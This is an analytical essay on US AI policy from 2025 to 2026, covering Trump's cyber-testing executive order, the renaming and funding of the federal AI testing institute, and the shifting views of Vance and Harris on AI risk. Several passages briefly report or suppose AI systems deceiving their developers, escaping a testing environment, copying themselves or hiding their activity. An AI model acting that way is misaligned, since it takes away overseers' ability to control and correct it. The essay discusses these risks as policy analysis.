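Trump signed the new order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) described it as an attempt to balance fears of catastrophic cyber risks with a broadly pro-innovation agenda. An earlier draft included a request that developers give 90 days of early access to their models, which the final version shortened to up to 30 days.

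The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

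This improves on Biden's threshold in one respect, because it measures what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it. But it covers only cyber capabilities, the tests are secret, and companies can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers refused to take part, if officials defined covered models narrowly or if the review period was too short. For more than 16 months before this order, the government had relied on CAISI's voluntary agreements to see new models early. The order gave the NSA the deciding role, and the Commerce Department became only one of the bodies the leading agencies had to consult.

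The administration also used compulsion, and by early July 2026 it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, which senior White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders argued over.

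These decisions are hard to reconcile with the Paris speech. Blocking a finished product is a heavier intervention than asking for its test results, as Biden's order did. It is also less predictable for companies, which can at least know in advance what a reporting rule requires.

Three days after the June order, Trump issued a memorandum on the use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires that systems adopted for this purpose be reliable, "steerable, and controllable". So the government was still somewhat concerned about control, at least over the AI it uses itself.

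### "Super Intelligence" and another new name

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explains that SI keeps AI's previous legal definition. The term therefore does not mean that a system exceeds human ability, as "superintelligence" does when researchers use it. Letters, websites, reports and policy documents must use the new term, but old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the existing one. Trump had tested the name in a poll on his social network, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured it over "superior intelligence".

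Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day, Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The signatures Trump posted alongside his own included those of Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. The accord is voluntary. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will monitor whether they do it.

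Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force, which includes Vance. Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Membership gives Vance a formal role in AI policy that the vice presidency alone does not.

CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the change had little to do with its work. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the same promise as Lutnick's announcement, to be industry's main point of contact for testing, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

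The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). It has no permanent head, so the director of NIST also runs it. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that a White House office had recently asked the institute's officials to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money.

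Transformer puts CAISI's budget higher, at about $15 million for the year, and British funding at almost six times that. Its budget figure is higher mainly because it counts a $10 million government loan, spread over two years. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also seems to have produced more useful results. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT 5.6, Mythos and Fable credit it with finding several vulnerabilities but don't credit CAISI with any.

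The Associated Press also reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research, but that claim is too broad. NIST's news list includes an item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model from August 2026. It also includes guidance that the institute issued under its new name, CAISI, on responding to incidents during training and testing, and a request for comments until February 2027 on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user. The public can still read about the institute's methods and some Chinese models, but not about how the most capable American models performed.

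### Retreat, new label or justified narrowing?

Commentators disagreed about the institute's renaming as soon as Lutnick announced it. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, relayed the more favourable view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name.

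Carvao's account best fits the harms to individuals. Discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content were in AISI's founding mission, but none is in CAISI's. Biden's order listed disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI use. Trump's action plan directed NIST to delete references to misinformation, though it still called for checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Harris had argued in London that addressing these harms was part of AI safety. Existing consumer and civil rights laws still apply to AI companies, but the institute is no longer tasked with helping regulators enforce them.

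The evidence of continuity is much stronger for catastrophic misuse. CAISI kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, with some of the same staff, and signed agreements with more companies than AISI had. Vance's remark about hand-wringing gave little sign of this. However, the government's authority changed, because developers of the largest models had a legal duty to report their tests under Biden but may choose whether to cooperate under Trump. The government has still shown that it may step in if a model alarms it enough.

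There is also a reasonable argument for narrowing the institute's work to national security. Companies can test for biased hiring decisions themselves, and outside researchers can often check, but few people outside government have the classified knowledge to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A small office could sensibly concentrate on the work that only the government can do. This would explain why watermarks disappeared from the mission, but not why an office with such an important job has had so little money, lost two directors in four months and had little influence when the government blocked a dangerous model.

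The argument is also weak on loss of control. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to AI security, which includes protecting them from outside attack. Loss of control is mainly a safety problem in this sense, but it could threaten national security as much as a stolen weapon design. Biden's order named it and required companies to report the results of any tests they had run for self-replication. CAISI's 2025 mission mentions covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, and the June 2026 order provides for measuring only cyber capabilities. According to ABC News, reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control had put the subject back on the president's agenda by September 2026, and he responded by asking the companies to police themselves.

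## Interviews and later remarks, May 2025 to late 2026

In May 2025, three months after the Paris speech, Vance sounded more worried about AI in an interview with Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at The New York Times. They spoke in Rome, at the US embassy to the Vatican, after Vance's private audience with Pope Leo XIV, according to Douthat's *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*. Much of the conversation was about religion, immigration and the courts. In the chapter list for the episode of *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*, "What worries Vance about AI" runs about four and a half minutes, and there is a separate chapter on jobs.

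### What Vance told Douthat

Vance was still optimistic about jobs. He said that people in the 1970s had expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, yet the United States now had more tellers, doing somewhat different work. The number of tellers did grow for decades, partly because banks needed fewer staff per branch and so opened more branches, but it has fallen since customers moved to online banking. Cash machines took over only one part of a teller's job, so they are weak evidence about AI, which might learn most of the tasks in many jobs.

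Vance was more pessimistic about AI's effects on life outside work. He feared that millions of teenagers would grow attached to chatbots designed to please them, and would then find other people less satisfying company because people have needs of their own. Harris would have counted this as an AI safety problem under the definition she gave in London, though Vance did not call it one.

Vance also said he had read *AI 2027* and was worried. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues had published this scenario the month before. In it, AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up. An American company then finds signs that its best model is deceiving it, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending the Americans press on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and in the other they slow down and keep control. Vance may not have believed the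 forecast, but by May 2025 he had read a detailed account of how people could lose control of AI, a risk he had not mentioned in Paris.

Vance told Douthat that the US government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on the changes AI would bring, but that the Catholic Church was, and he hoped the new Pope would take on that role. But Catholic News Agency (2025) reported that in the same interview he explained why, as vice president, he could not simply "do everything the Holy Father tells me". A papal warning about AI might therefore influence Vance and the public, but he did not promise to turn it into policy.

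### The race with China

Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. If America paused and China carried on, he said, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

This reasoning has some force. If both countries are close to building a system that nobody can control, an American pause would not stop China from building it, and the United States might give up its lead for nothing. But the argument is strongest for dangers such as military domination, where it matters a great deal which country builds the system first. If the danger is loss of control, winning the race is worth much less, because the winner cannot control the system either.

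The argument's main weakness is that it makes American restraint depend on a rival's choice. If officials in Beijing reason the same way, each government will continue because it expects the other to, even if both would rather stop together. Vance asked what China would do, and a government can try to find out by negotiating. A country with a year's lead could also pause for six months and still be ahead, although this becomes harder as the gap narrows.

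A year after the interview, the Trump administration seemed more open to negotiation. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described reports of possible coordination between the United States and China shortly before Trump's trip to China in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that a dialogue on AI safety will take at least one or two years and lead to a flexible set of arrangements, such as channels between technical experts, rather than a single arms-control treaty. One obstacle is that many Chinese agencies have a stake in the subject, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

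Fear of losing the race is also a weaker objection to measures short of a pause. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, argued for such measures in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), saying that stronger safety need not mean losing to China. Trump's June 2026 executive order is consistent with this view, since it invited developers to show the government some models up to 30 days early.

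### Vance's remarks in 2026

In late May 2026 Vance told graduates of the US Air Force Academy that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines", according to *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026). This was new, because in Paris he had set no limits on how the American military should use AI. The principle's practical meaning depends on what counts as a human decision. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target that software has chosen may be exercising little judgment. The principle also applies to soldiers and commanders, and places no requirements on the companies that build the models.

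By July, Vance had also discussed AI with the conservative commentator Michael Knowles. The Daily Wire reported that Vance wanted America to stay competitive with China while preventing AI from becoming a tool for social harm, and that he considered curing disease a good use of AI.

Vance used stronger language in a podcast interview with Bryce Crawford, a Christian host, which Lotz reported on 2 September. He said there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around things happening at some AI companies. One example was a "burial ceremony" for a retired AI model, possibly the funeral that fans held in 2025 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. He also called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Neither example involves catastrophic risk. The vocabulary was new, but he had already told Douthat that he worried about people treating machines as companions.

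Later that month Amodei published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down to give companies and governments time to find and reduce the dangers. Altman, Nadella and Demis Hassabis of Google endorsed his call. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade".

Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) adds that Vance did not think Americans should be "scared of anything" and said the administration wanted to regulate AI intelligently. Trump had gone further, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

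In the Trojan horse remark, Vance repeated the argument about incumbents he had made in the Senate and in Paris. But he weakened it the same week on the *All-In Podcast*, a business and technology show. Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes him as saying that everybody he knew considered Amodei "very earnest" and that Amodei's position was "not about regulatory capture" (an industry using regulation for its own benefit). If Amodei is sincere, suspicion of his motives is not a good reason to reject his proposal.

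Vance also objected that companies were building "Frankenstein" and then asking for a "one-world governance structure" to deal with it. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said. If it was too late for that, he said, they should build defences and give them to the companies that needed them. He complained that Anthropic's newest models had produced a hacking tool while companies desperate to defend against it could not get the means to do so.

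Vance's advice to stop has the same problem he had raised with Douthat. If Anthropic stopped alone, its competitors could carry on, just as China could if the United States stopped alone. A company that believes this has a good reason to ask the government for rules that bind everyone. Vance accepted this reasoning when it excused his own government from pausing, but not when AI companies used it. As Sunil describes the essay, Amodei asked for a slower pace, which is much less than a world government for AI.

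Vance's complaint about defensive tools is more reasonable, since a hospital or a bank cannot fix flaws it does not know about. But a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so its developer has to decide whom to trust with it. Earlier that summer, the Trump administration had itself made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Some members of Congress compared AI to Frankenstein's monster for the opposite purpose, to present a warning from the monster's creator as a reason for the government to act. Hale (2026), in *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, reported on 14 September that lawmakers wanted to set up guardrails before the midterm elections.

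On 29 September, after a White House meeting with technology leaders, Vance gave his most detailed account of what he would do about AI risks. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that he complained of "doomerism" and said many Americans imagined Skynet, the fictional AI in the *Terminator* films that takes over nuclear weapons and sends out robots to kill people. "That's actually not gonna happen," he said. He thought careless developers could build products that hurt people. He called cyber capability "the most obvious negative use case" of frontier models so far, and said the best response was good cyber defence.

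Vance wanted to rely first on competition and existing product liability law, under which people can sue a company whose defective product injures them. If that failed, the government could "build it out from there". He also said that regulations "can actually make us safer" and be consistent with innovation if the government is careful and deliberate about them.

Vance now named a danger from American models, a safety measure for developers and circumstances in which he would accept new rules, none of which he had named in Paris. He did not say, however, how anyone would know that liability and competition had failed. His statement about regulation and innovation is close to Harris's rejection of the "false choice", which the White House's *ICYMI* had highlighted in 2023.

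Product liability works well for many ordinary harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, an injured user can sue, and the threat of lawsuits encourages the developer to be careful. Liability works much less well for catastrophes, because the damage could far exceed what the company can pay and a court can act only afterwards. Trying existing remedies first is sensible when early failures are small enough to learn from. Competition can encourage caution, but it can also discourage it, since a company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to one that does not.

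Vance was right that films are a poor guide to the risks of AI, but an AI system could escape its developers' control without Skynet's robots or nuclear weapons, for example by copying itself to other computers or hiding what it is doing. A Chinese model had reportedly escaped a testing environment the month before. Vance's remark about careless developers is closer to the problem, though he does not seem to have connected it to loss of control. A company could lose control of a model by deploying it before finding out how it behaves.

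### Harris since leaving office

Harris has spoken about AI less often than Vance since January 2025. In March 2025 she appeared at HumanX, an AI conference in Las Vegas, according to Tech Brew's *Policymakers weigh in on the future of US AI regulation* (2025). That October she raised concerns about the "risks and harms" of unchecked AI at an event for women in business, according to Fortune's video *Kamala Harris voices concern over "risks and harms" of unchecked AI* (2025).

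Harris's most substantial statement came on 14 October 2026 at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul. The Straits Times' *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026), a Reuters report, says she named cybersecurity threats, AI-enabled weapons and systems escaping human control as existential dangers. She wanted governments and companies to act immediately because "the window is shutting", and she said any safeguards would require having AI developers "at the table".

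The first two dangers resemble the cyberattacks and biological weapons in her London speech, but the third is new. Both London examples involved people misusing AI. In that speech she had also extended the word "existential" to cover harms to a single person, whereas in Seoul she applied it to three dangers that could each affect whole countries. Catastrophic risk took up three sentences near the beginning of the London speech, but it was the centre of her warning in Seoul.

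It is less clear that Harris has given up her concern with the full spectrum of AI risks. The news reports from Seoul don't mention biased algorithms, deepfakes or disinformation, but reporters usually lead with the most dramatic warnings, and the audience at a foreign policy institute had come to hear about security. Nothing she said there contradicts her view that present harms are also part of AI safety.

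Harris also urged the United States to work with China on international rules and standards. "There is room for cooperation where our interests are aligned," she said. In London she had promised to create new rules with "our allies and partners", as The Washington Times (2023) reported, so the emphasis on working with a rival was new for her. It was less so for the Biden administration, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China. In November 2024, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

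Harris has proposed a new federal body to oversee AI development and testing, and a treaty with China and other countries to regulate dangerous uses of AI and the speed of its development. The exact terms are uncertain because the source, News Radio 920's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026), is a brief summary citing The Next Web. It also cites Forbes as reporting that she compared AI with past international efforts to regulate nuclear technology and argued that America can win the AI race and ensure safety at the same time.

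A treaty on the speed of development would go well beyond Harris's London speech, in which she called for oversight and legislation but did not suggest slowing down. It would also address the weakness in Vance's argument about China, because each country could agree to restrain itself if the other did. Compliance would be difficult to check. Inspectors can look for missile silos and uranium plants, and they could perhaps monitor the large data centres used to train frontier models. They would find it much harder to detect a better training method, which a few researchers could develop in secret. The reports do not explain how Harris would deal with this.

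### Why their positions may have moved

Conviction explains Vance's views about incumbents fairly well. He expressed the same suspicion of them as a senator in 2024, in Paris in 2025 and to reporters in September 2026, although he made an exception for Amodei that same week. His discomfort with artificial companions has lasted since at least the Rome interview and fits his religious views. Lotz observes that his hesitancy about some uses of AI differs in tone from the administration's support for deregulation and data centres, so he was not merely repeating its message.

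Events better explain his new concern about hacking. In Paris he had worried about authoritarian governments using AI, but by September 2026 he was warning about what hackers could do with American models. In between, the administration had confronted models with advanced cyber capabilities. Axios described a "fire-alarm moment" behind what it called Washington's "AI safety pivot" in May. Vance's position moved in the same direction as his government's, so it is hard to tell how much he changed his own mind.

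Vance's audiences also differed. He told future officers that humans must make life-and-death decisions, talked about satanic influences with a Christian podcaster, and criticised AI companies on a technology show. Unscripted answers are usually better evidence of a politician's views than prepared speeches, but politicians still adapt to the person asking. The remarks he repeated to several kinds of audience deserve more weight than the colourful ones he made once. None of these remarks commits the government to anything, although Vance now has a seat on the Super Intelligence Force.

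Harris's supporters can cite her London speech as evidence of conviction, since her concern about biological weapons and cyberattacks predates the alarm of 2026. Transformer judged that concern serious in 2024. *Kamala's New AI Warning Meets Her Old 'It's Two Letters!' Explanation* (Arama, 2026), a critical post on the conservative site RedState, contrasts a September warning from Harris with her much-mocked 2023 remark that AI was, first of all, two letters. The remark was clumsy, but it is a poor reason to dismiss her warnings about the risks.

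An electoral motive is harder to rule out. Harris was campaigning for Democrats before the midterm elections when she spoke in Seoul, and she said she had not decided whether to run for president in 2028. In August, Axios had asked possible Democratic candidates about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt AI development for its article *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). None supported the proposal and almost none criticised it. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, replied, "A pause is fine — but then what?" About half, including Harris, did not respond.

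Less than two months later, Harris warned about losing control of AI, and reports linked her to a treaty that would cover the speed of AI development. By then the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, which made the idea easier for a cautious politician to support. She may have waited until it was politically safe to say what she already believed, or the executives' warnings may have persuaded her.
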